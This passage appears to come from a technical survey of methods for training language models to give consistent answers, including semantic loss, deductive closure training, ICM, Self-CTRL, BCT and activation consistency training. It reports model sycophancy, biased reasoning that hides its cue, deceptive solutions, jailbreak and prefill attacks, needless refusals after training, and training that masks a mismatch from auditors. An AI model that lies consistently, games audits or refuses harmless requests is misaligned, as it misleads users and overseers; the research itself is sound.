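The hard constraint allows no contradictions. Training improves a model in small steps, and a rule that is either met or broken doesn't show which small changes would reduce contradictions. Developers therefore enforce it when the model answers, for instance by discarding contradictory sets of answers. Pres and colleagues cite REFLEX as an example.

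The weighted penalty discourages contradictions but still allows some. If λ is 2, cutting the violation rate by one percentage point offsets a 0.02 loss in the ordinary objective. Reinforcement learning can use φ if developers turn the group's score into a reward for each answer. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026), which trains models on spatial reasoning, does this for pairs of answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards each answer based on its average similarity to the answers to other paraphrases of the question.

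The projection moves the model towards whichever consistent way of answering, *Q*, is closest to its current behaviour. Closest here means having the lowest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers usually approximate the projection by fine-tuning the model on its own answers that pass the checks.

### Consistent but useless answers

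All three forms keep the ordinary objective because a model can be consistent in several useless ways, including constant evasion. For example, a model that always says yes passes every paraphrase check and every rule of the form "if it is a bird, it has feet", although it fails negation checks. Adding more kinds of rules excludes some of these solutions, but a model could still evade every question or tell a consistent false story.

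As a safeguard, Pres and colleagues suggest either simultaneously training the model to give helpful, specific answers or limiting how far it can move from its original behaviour. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) does both, with a reward for informative answers and a KL term that discourages generic ones.

In an early experiment, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, asked BERT to fill in blanks such as "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___". They wrote 328 such patterns for 38 relations and measured how often BERT gave the same answer to two patterns about the same fact.

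They then trained BERT to give similar probabilities under every wording. If *Q*ₙ is the distribution over possible answers under wording *n*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{para}}=\sum_{n<m}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_n\|Q_m)+\mathrm{KL}(Q_m\|Q_n)\big].$$

Suppose the only two candidates are NBC and ABC, and the model gives NBC a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other. The loss is 0.54. It falls to zero if both probabilities become 0.9, but also if both become 0.1, so a loss of zero doesn't show whether the model favors the right network.

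Elazar and colleagues combined this loss with BERT's ordinary training on the same sentences. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others:

| Training | Accuracy | Same answer across wordings | Correct under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Paraphrase loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
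| Always the commonest answer (no model) | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

With the paraphrase loss alone, BERT became much more consistent but lost most of its accuracy, becoming less accurate than a program that always gives the most common answer. With both losses, consistency rose by 5.8 points, but ordinary training alone produced nearly half of that gain. The improvement did not carry over to a separate test of reading comprehension with paraphrased questions.

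Later work tries to choose a better answer for the model to give under every wording of a question. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) takes the answer that most wordings produce and trains the model to give it under the others too, skipping questions without a majority. Across 11 datasets, this raised agreement by 11.6% and F1 by 8.9% on average. In the same tests, an older method that trains the model to answer every pair of wordings more alike left agreement almost unchanged. Training on the majority answer helps if most wordings produce the truth, but if a model lies under most of them, it would remove the model's honest answers.

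Making a model's answers agree across paraphrases also addresses only part of the problem. In Gu and Chen's tests, GPT-5.4-mini handled passive-voice rewordings far better than logical ones. Reducing logical contradictions requires a loss that represents logical rules.

### The semantic loss

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced such a loss. It treats the model's probabilities as independent chances and calculates how likely a random set of answers would be to satisfy a rule. If the model gives statement *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, and *z*ᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

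$$L_{\text{sem}}=-\log\sum_{z\text{ satisfies the rule}}\;\prod_i p_i^{z_i}(1-p_i)^{1-z_i}.$$

Suppose a model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a sparrow has feet" a probability of 0.4, and the rule is that the first implies the second. Only a yes to "bird" with a no to "feet" breaks the rule, and that combination has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The rule therefore holds with a probability of 0.46, and the loss is −log 0.46, or 0.78. The table compares two ways of reducing the loss.

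| Change | P(bird) | P(feet) | Probability that the rule holds | Loss | Loss if "bird" is known to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Affirm "feet" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Deny "bird" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.91 |

Denying that a sparrow is a bird gives a slightly lower loss than accepting that it has feet. The rule alone does not determine which belief is true. The last column adds a known fact, so only "yes" to both statements counts as satisfying the rule. Denying that a sparrow is a bird then gives a very high loss.

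Without a known fact, the direction of training depends on the model's confidence. Models produce probabilities from log-odds, and the loss pushes on the log-odds of "bird" and "feet" in the ratio (1 − P(bird)) to P(feet). In the example this is 0.1 to 0.4, so training pushes four times as hard towards accepting "feet" as towards denying "bird". If the model is instead lying about the feet, as in the ConCoRD example, and gives "bird" 0.95 and "feet" 0.02, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.02. Training then pushes harder towards denying "bird", which is true. These ratios are only a rough guide, because both answers depend on the same weights in a real model. Still, a confident lie seems to have the same advantage here as it has with a solver.

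Treating the answers as independent also penalizes uncertainty. If a model gives a claim and its negation 0.5 each, its probabilities are consistent because they add up to 1. The semantic loss is still 0.69, because two independent draws would make both statements true or both false half the time. The loss approaches zero only as the model becomes certain that one is true and the other false. This discourages hedging, but it can also make a model more confident than its evidence justifies. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can bias what a model learns.

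### Training on logical rules

Calanzone and colleagues used the semantic loss to fine-tune language models on BeliefBank. A rule involving many statements has too many combinations of answers to list, so they first convert each rule into a compact circuit that adds up the probabilities. Converting a BeliefBank rule and computing its loss takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

Training Macaw-Large with the penalty on 796 statements about seven entities, including the albatross and the daffodil, raised its F1 score on 85 other animals and plants from 0.81 to 0.96. Its violation rate on implications fell from 17% to 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements reduced F1 to 0.03. About 90% of the statements were false, and the model had learned to answer no to almost everything.

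This comparison favours the semantic loss, because the rules supply information about facts that are left out of ordinary fine-tuning. If the model learns that an albatross is a bird and that birds can fly, it has in effect been given a label for "an albatross can fly". The rules mainly help when labels are scarce. When both methods had 75% of the labelled facts, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on F1, at 0.97 against 0.95, and both had a violation rate of 2%.

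Calanzone and colleagues also trained three versions of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 open-weight model. They trained the first only on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, the second on implications together with the known truth value of each premise, and the third on both. The table gives violation rates on the test entities, averaged over four ways of asking for an answer. Reverse implication uses negated sentences, such as "if a sparrow does not have feet, it is not a bird".

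| Training | Accuracy (F1) | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 66% | 55% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 90% | 24% | 70% |
| Negation | 0.22 | 52% | 86% | 32% |
| Implication with known premises | 0.98 | 99% | 1% | 48% |
| Both | 0.75 | 18% | 24% | 18% |

Training on the implication rule almost eliminated violations of it and made the model far more accurate, but the model then gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. It would have seemed almost perfectly consistent if tested only on implications. Training on both rules gave the best overall balance, at the expense of some accuracy. Training on both had a similar effect on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, reducing negation violations from 58% to 20% and implication violations from 46% to 24%.

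The version trained only on the negation rule learned it narrowly. It broke the rule in 8% of cases when asked to answer "true" or "false" and never when asked for "yes" or "no". Training seems to have used only these two formats. When asked for "correct" or "incorrect", or "right" or "wrong", it broke the rule at least 99% of the time. The version trained on both rules generalized much better, breaking the negation rule in 9% to 24% of cases in each of the four formats.

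A test on different material, EntailmentBank, used chains of scientific statements that were all true, so even a useless model that agreed with everything could score well. The version trained on implications satisfied 98% of the rules, compared with 63% to 87% for the original model at most chain lengths. But when asked for "yes" or "no", it answered yes to 2,557 of 2,635 statements and gave invalid replies to the other 78. The negation-only version also never answered no in this format, and it satisfied 99% of the implications. The version trained on both rules answered no 486 times and satisfied only 62% to 64% of them.

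Calanzone and colleagues also trained the model on properties of six general categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested whether it applied them to 432 narrower ones. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and implication violations fell from 37% to 20%, but reverse-implication violations rose from 16% to 41%.

The semantic loss may improve accuracy most when the rules leave few possible answers. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) used it as a weighted penalty for neural networks on 18 tasks. F1 barely changed on average, but it rose by 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku, where the rules nearly determine the solution. Rules constrain everyday facts less tightly, so many false sets of beliefs can satisfy them. Calanzone and colleagues warn that someone could train a model on invalid rules to steer it towards chosen conclusions.

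### Keeping a hidden choice stable

A model can also be inconsistent about something it has not said. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, asked models to secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had chosen, so that the question could not influence later answers.

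GPT-4o's reported choice changed in 43% of turns, although a judge model found no contradictions in its visible answers. Several numbers can fit the same answers, so a model can switch between them without visibly contradicting itself. GPT-4o may instead have had no fixed choice and picked a number that fit its answers whenever the researchers asked.

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B on 1,009 conversations without visible contradictions. They trained it with a KL penalty that kept the probabilities for the ten numbers close to those in its first report, with an ordinary loss on its reports, or with both.

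| Training | Turns in which the choice changed | Conversations with a visible contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 100% |
| Ordinary loss | 31.6% | 14.3% |
| KL penalty | 14.0% | 100% |
| Both | 14.5% | 95.2% |

The KL penalty made the hidden choice more stable but left a contradiction in every conversation, while the ordinary loss removed most visible contradictions but did little to stabilize the hidden choice. Judging from the percentages, each version was tested on only about 21 conversations, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the two losses is large. A low violation rate in a model's visible answers is therefore weak evidence that it has a stable belief.

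This penalty also differs from the paraphrase loss in that it pulls every later report towards the first one, whether or not the first was true. If it were applied to factual questions, it would teach a model that began with a lie to repeat that lie.

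## Fine-tuning on the model's own consistent answers

A model can also produce its own training data for consistency. It answers a group of related questions, a selection step keeps the answers that fit together, and fine-tuning makes those answers more likely. Pres and colleagues compare one such method to a single round of projection towards the nearest consistent behaviour. Nobody has to supply correct answers, but the selection step still needs a way to choose which answer to keep when two conflict.

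### Training on what a statement implies

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that logically follows from them. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) try to bring a model's beliefs closer to including everything they imply. They start with a seed statement from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes several statements that the seed implies and several that contradict it, then estimates the probability that each statement, including the seed, is true.

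The selection step considers every way of labelling the group true or false. It rules out any labelling in which the seed is true but one of its implications is false or one of its contradictions is true. From the rest, it picks the most probable:

$$T^*=\arg\max_{T\text{ consistent}}\;\prod_j p(t_j\mid r_j),$$

where *t*ⱼ is the label of statement *r*ⱼ. The model then trains on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, it also trains on the false ones, as examples of claims to reject.

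Suppose the seed is "a swallow is a fish". The model gives its implication, "a swallow has gills", a probability of 0.3, and the contradictory statement "a swallow is a bird" a probability of 0.8. The result depends on how firmly the model asserts the seed:

| Probability of "fish" | Fish, gills, not a bird | Bird, no gills, not a fish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.048 | **0.112** |
| 0.95 | **0.057** | 0.028 |

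At 0.80, training teaches the model that a swallow is a bird, but above about 0.90 it teaches the model that a swallow has gills and is not a bird. As with ConCoRD, the method does not correct a lie that the model states confidently enough.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known people and things. The model wrote all the seeds itself.

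| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (prompt with four examples) | 71.7% |
| Seeds only | 80.0% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
| Full method | 83.5% |

The consistency step improved accuracy by six points over training on the same generated statements without it. However, training on the seeds alone produced most of the gain, and its result was not significantly different from the full method's.

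The training also did better than correcting the model's answers afterward. For each test claim, Akyürek and colleagues had the model generate a small graph of implications and contradictions, much as REFLEX does, and looked for the best consistent labels. This correction reached 77.7%. Versions of the training that used statements generated from the same test claims, but not the claims' labels, reached 80.3% to 85.5%.

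The test for contradictions used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as the claims that Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. But the reported accuracy figures imply that the share in which it rejected both rose from 18.4% to 27.6%, so much of the apparent gain in coherence came from the model answering "false" more often.

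A proof in the same paper shows when training on self-generated answers should help, for a simplified version without the consistency step. Let *p*\* be the lowest probability that a seed answer is right. If seeing a correct seed multiplies the chance of a right answer to a related question by at least 1/*p*\* on average, training will not make that answer less likely. With 80% of seeds right, a correct seed has to raise the chance by a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%. The guarantee disappears for a model whose starting beliefs are mostly wrong. If only 30% of seeds are right, a correct seed has to more than triple the chance, which is impossible for any question the model already gets right more than 30% of the time.

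### Spreading a false statement

When the seed is new information, such as the name of a new prime minister, Akyürek and colleagues fix its truth value at 1, so the selection step can never reject it. In the swallow example, the model would then learn the claim about gills no matter how strongly it believed that a swallow is a bird.

They tested this on MQUAKE, a set of questions about the consequences of changed facts. The changed facts are deliberately false, so an answer counts as correct if it follows from them. The table shows accuracy after adding different numbers of changed facts.

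| Method | 10 facts | 100 facts | 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the facts alone | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Looking the facts up in an external memory | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Deductive Closure Training | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

MQUAKE directly tests what happens when the starting statement is wrong. With 1,000 facts, the model drew the false conclusion nearly four times as often as after ordinary fine-tuning, so the method spread the error, although the model still did not draw most of the false conclusions. One seed linked Chauncey Billups, an American basketball player, with the Finnish ball game pesäpallo, and from this the model generated the claim that Billups was born in Finland. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to train a model towards false but logically consistent claims.

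Many of the implications the model generates also don't strictly follow from the seed statement. In a manual check of those generated for MQUAKE, only 30% to 36% strictly followed, although 69% to 78% were plausible. In other tests, a second check by the model discards many bad inferences, but also many good ones. In one sample of 100 generated statements, 74 were valid. The check kept 33, of which 27 were valid.

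Generating implications also partly overcomes the reversal curse. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements naming a celebrity's parent, the model correctly named the parent's child only 2.2% of the time. Deductive Closure Training raised this to 48.3%. In two tests that linked people with descriptions, accuracy in the reverse direction reached only 10.7% and 15.7%. The model was trained on some reversed statements that it had generated itself, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean it learned to connect the two directions.

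### Agreement between answering and judging

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "false" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, filter this kind of disagreement out of the data they use to fine-tune a model. They ask the model a question, then ask it in a separate prompt to judge its answer. They keep the pair only if the answer and judgement agree, and fine-tune the model to produce both. They then use the tuned model to generate a larger set of agreeing pairs, and train the original model again on those.

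A model that approved of every answer would pass such a filter. In some tasks, the model must therefore generate deliberately wrong answers as well as right ones, and a wrong answer passes only if the model rejects it when acting as a judge. In other tasks, the judge chooses between two options presented in random order.

They trained Alpaca-30B, an open-weight model from 2023, on six tasks that included arithmetic, general knowledge and replies to harmful questions. The table gives averages across the tasks.

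| Training | Answer and judgement agree | Accuracy as judge | Score for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 79.9% | 63.9% |
| All pairs, without the filter | 63.4% | 81.1% | 64.2% |
| Filtered, round 1 | 85.9% | 87.2% | 76.4% |
| Filtered, round 2 | 93.0% | 88.3% | 77.5% |
| Filtered, round 3 | 94.1% | 88.4% | 73.9% |

Almost all the gain in quality came in the first round. In the third round, the model agreed with itself slightly more often, but its answers got worse. The largest drop was on a task in which the model changes one number in a sum to reach a given total. Its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.5%, although agreement stayed at 97%.

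Li and colleagues explain that if a model judges answers much better than it produces them, or the reverse, the pairs that pass the filter mostly reflect the better skill, so training improves only the weaker one. If the model is better at some things when answering and at others when judging, both skills can improve. The filter works because answers the model accepts as a judge are more often right. On general-knowledge questions, accepted answers matched the reference answer about 10 percentage points more often than the others did.

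This advantage shrinks when the model starts out weaker. With Alpaca-7B, agreement on harmful questions rose from 58.1% to 71.2%, but the model was a worse judge (85.1%) than after training without the filter (89.9%). On a task of rewriting text in a given style, agreement rose from 60.7% to 82.2%, but the rewrites became slightly worse.

If a model lies in its answer but judges that answer honestly, the same filter would discard the pair, so training would not reinforce the lie. The only lies left in the training data would be those the model also endorses when judging, because those pairs pass.

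### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for a consistent set of labels across a whole dataset before any training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed it for tasks too difficult for people to label reliably. Its input is a pretrained model, one without the later training that turns it into an assistant, and a list of unlabelled claims. It scores a set of labels *D* as

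$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i, D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\})-I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts the label *y*ᵢ of each claim *x*ᵢ, given all the other labelled claims. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled true. The weight α is usually 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score compares four sets of labels.

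| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | 0 | **−21** |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | 0 | −102 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.7 | 4 | −75 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.2 | 0 | −322 |

The second set reverses every label in the first and has equally few contradictions. The first set scores higher only because of the model's existing idea of harmlessness. Labeling everything true creates two contradictions, each counted in both orders, but still scores higher than the reversed set because the penalty is small. In practice, too, the penalty left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

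The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels that score highest. If the new labels raise the total score, ICM keeps them. Otherwise, it keeps them with probability exp(Δ/*T*), where Δ is the change in score. *T* falls during the search, so ICM accepts fewer and fewer changes that lower the score. The final labels then serve as fine-tuning data for the model or as examples in its prompt.

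The next table compares models fine-tuned on three kinds of labels. The supplied labels are the benchmark's own, except in the last row, where each comes from a single human annotator.

| Task | ICM's labels | Supplied labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
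| Telling an author's gender from a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

Human annotators guessed the author's gender correctly only about 60% of the time, so the model was using an ability here that its teachers would have lacked. An older method that relies only on logical consistency scored 63.0% on TruthfulQA. It searches inside the model for a signal that takes opposite values for a claim and its negation, but many signals unrelated to truth can also do this.

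Wen and colleagues also used ICM with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to score replies while training an assistant by reinforcement learning. A different Anthropic reward model scored this assistant as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. On a public test of reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate than the one trained on ICM's labels.

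Wen and colleagues also built sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and models learned less from them than from ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's wrong labels probably reflect the model's own misconceptions, which training would reinforce.

### When the starting labels or beliefs are wrong

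ICM can recover from bad initial labels. In a test on TruthfulQA with Llama 8B, Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, and accuracy dropped only moderately, because the search can revisit early labels and correct them. The search often got stuck when they instead started with every example labeled, either at random or with the model's own first guesses. The test with wrong labels changed only a few examples and left the model's knowledge intact, so it is little evidence of how ICM would perform with a model that is wrong about the subject.

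ICM also fails when the model would not use the intended criterion without being told it. In one test, the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

A more worrying failure is that the labels may follow an idea that stands out more than truth. Labels for what the user wants to hear, for example, can be as easy to predict as labels for what is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested a range of methods that work without correct labels on LIAR, a collection of political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Adding sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user,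 to mathematics problems did more damage than adding differences in grammatical tense. The study suggests that sycophancy stands out more to the model.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain mathematically why the pretrained model decides the direction. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log probability under that model. Equivalently, a coherent set is one that the model can encode in few bits: a set with a joint probability of 1/8 takes three. Suppose the correct answers take *C* bits, and training chooses answers by balancing coherence against agreement with *N* known labels. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

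$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\frac{4C+2\log_2 e+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With 1,000 labels and δ at 0.05, the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 54% if the truth takes 50 bits to encode, but only 10% if it takes 200. If the model assigns the truth a low enough probability, the formula guarantees nothing. It also requires known labels, which ICM does not use. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence alone often works because the pretrained model has already learned many correct answers.

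In their experiments, Llama-3.2-1B repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. In early trials, some runs collapsed, which they attribute to the search settling too soon on coherent but poor answers. Basing half the new answers on the original prompt instead of the latest answers made collapse less common.

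In another small test, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and deceptive ones, meant to be wrong but convincing, for groups of about five related mathematics problems. Qwen3-0.6B, a far weaker model, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did, so a score based on coherence separated the two kinds better. GPT-5 was not told to make its deceptive solutions agree with each other, so the result may not extend to a model that tries to keep its lies consistent.

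### Matching a model's description of itself to its behaviour

A model can also contradict itself by describing its behaviour wrongly. When asked how it handled requests involving discrimination, Llama-3.1-8B answered that it would not respond to them, but then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's descriptions match its behaviour. The model describes how it handles a type of request and, in a separate conversation, responds to a request of that type. A score φ measures how well the description fits the response, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

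Unlike the other methods, Self-CTRL lets the developer choose which side moves:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{behaviour}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{description}}.$$

When λ is 0, only the description receives the consistency reward, so training changes it to match the behaviour. When λ is 1, training changes the behaviour to match the description, and values in between change both.

A test with simulated coins shows the first option in a case where the fit can be calculated exactly. The researchers trained Llama to imitate 100 coins with different biases, but told it the true bias of only 50. For 40 of the others, they rewarded it for reporting a bias that made its own simulated flips likely. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, reporting 0.7 scores −0.61 per flip, compared with −0.69 for reporting 0.5. On the ten coins left out of this training, the fit between reported and simulated biases (R²,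 where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The reports also came closer to the true biases, because the model had learned to imitate the coins fairly well. If it had learned them wrongly, the same reward would have favoured reports that matched its own flips over reports of the true biases.

In the safety tests, eight versions of a judge model, each with a different ethical outlook, decided whether a response followed the stated rule. Pres and colleagues then gave the model's rules to Gemini, which wrote new requests that the model should refuse under those rules. The original model refused 36% of them. After training on descriptions, the model refused 92% of the requests written from its new rules. After training on behaviour, it refused 62%, but the success rate of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 15% to 0.5%. That version also refused 10% of harmless requests,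 compared with 3% for the version trained on descriptions. The version trained on both refused 91% of Gemini's requests, and 3.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench succeeded.

When a model's behaviour is bad, training on descriptions can make the model consistent without correcting the behaviour. In one example, a user asked the model to point out university applicants from minority backgrounds who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The original model's rule prohibited promoting discrimination, but the model agreed to help, and none of the eight judges found its rule and its answer consistent. After training on behaviour, the model refused. After training on descriptions, it still agreed to help, but its rule now prohibited things such as suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. All eight judges found the rule and the answer consistent in both cases. Training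 on descriptions therefore removed the mismatch that would have alerted an auditor, though the new rule at least no longer implies that the model would refuse.

A rule can also fit the model's behaviour by being vague. In early runs, the model often settled on general principles such as "be safe", which fit almost any response. Pres and colleagues therefore asked it for specific conditions. They also rewarded it for engaging with requests, so that it could not become consistent by refusing everything. These measures worked less well for Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly all the training requests. With so few refusals to explain, a vague rule could score as well as a precise one, and the model's descriptions became only slightly better at predicting its behaviour.

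## Training for the same answer under different prompts

A model can give different answers to the same question because of an irrelevant detail in the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Two training methods target this inconsistency by pairing a clean prompt with a version that contains an irrelevant cue, then training the model to treat the second like the first. Pres and colleagues' general objective also covers the problem, since they treat sycophancy as a failure to give the same answer when only the user's stated preference changes. Some of these changed answers are lies in the sense used here, because the model may represent the user's answer as false and still give it.

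### Matching the outputs

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the first method, known as BCT. They asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions and recorded its reasoning and answers. They then added a cue pointing to a randomly chosen option and fine-tuned the model to give the recorded response anyway. If *x* is the clean prompt, *x̃* the prompt with the cue and *p*₀ the model before training, the loss is

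$$L_{\text{BCT}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid \tilde{x}),\qquad y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x).$$

This training doesn't require labels for the right answers. The model is less likely to learn simply to oppose the user, because the cue is random and sometimes points to the right option.

In one example, GPT-3.5 was given a prompt without a cue and reasoned that an oil spill reduces the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt included a cue favouring option B, it argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. It did not mention the cue, so someone who read only the second response would see an ordinary argument.

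Chua and colleagues trained the model only on prompts with suggested answers and tested nine kinds of cue on new questions. For most cues, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the answer changed. For the control, they trained the model on its own responses to prompts without cues.

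| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrongly answered example in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the effect of the untrained cues by an average of 37%. It did little to reduce the effect of the order of the options, probably because the order adds no text that the model could learn to ignore. BCT also can't train on this cue directly, since every prompt has to list the options in some order.

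Some of the biased reasoning contained no contradiction that a consistency check could find. Chua and colleagues read 971 responses to exam questions and found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's were biased but internally coherent. BCT reduced this to 15.1%, without anyone telling the model which arguments were wrong.

The benefit did not extend to paraphrases. Across ten wordings of each question, the spread of GPT-3.5's answers was 1.01 bits before BCT and 1.10 after, where zero would mean that all the answers agreed. Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests that the model had become somewhat too likely to disregard what users wrote.

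### Matching the activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal processing under different prompts. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A cue near the start can alter the activations for everything after it, including the question.

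They first tested whether restoring the clean activations would help the model avoid the wrong answer suggested by a cue. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a prompt with a cue and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%. Overwriting the activations in a single layer raised it only to 65%.

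Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. If *h* is the activation at token *t* and layer *l*, and θ₀ stands for the original weights, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\operatorname*{average}_{t,\,l}\;\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2.$$

The average covers only the ending that the two prompts share. If one prompt puts "A math expert usually answers (B)" before a question about 2 + 2, training compares the activations for the question and its options but skips that sentence. Early attempts to match activations at every position made the model behave erratically. If the cue comes at the end of the prompt, the shared ending is much shorter, so ACT has less to train on.

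Irpan and colleagues applied both methods to sycophancy and to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in other text, such as a role-playing game, to get past a model's refusals. For jailbreaks, they trained on requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were wrapped. The table shows how often the model avoided a suggested wrong answer and how often jailbreaks succeeded on the ClearHarm test.

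| Model | Avoided suggestion: untrained | ACT | BCT | Jailbreaks succeeded: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

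The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT stopped far more jailbreaks. It also caused more needless refusals. Gemini answered 98.1% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks before training, 95.2% after ACT, and 73.1% after BCT. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would prevent many of these refusals.

The two losses also changed Gemma 3 4B differently. BCT pushed the activations for clean and cued prompts further apart, while ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss. A model can therefore give more consistent answers while processing the two prompts less similarly internally.

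*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that ACT and a related method that matches attention patterns give almost no benefit against a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. The prompt is the same with and without the attack, so its activations contain no difference for these methods to correct. The paper found that BCT still provided a useful training signal because it acts on the reply.

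### Learning to ignore correct cues too

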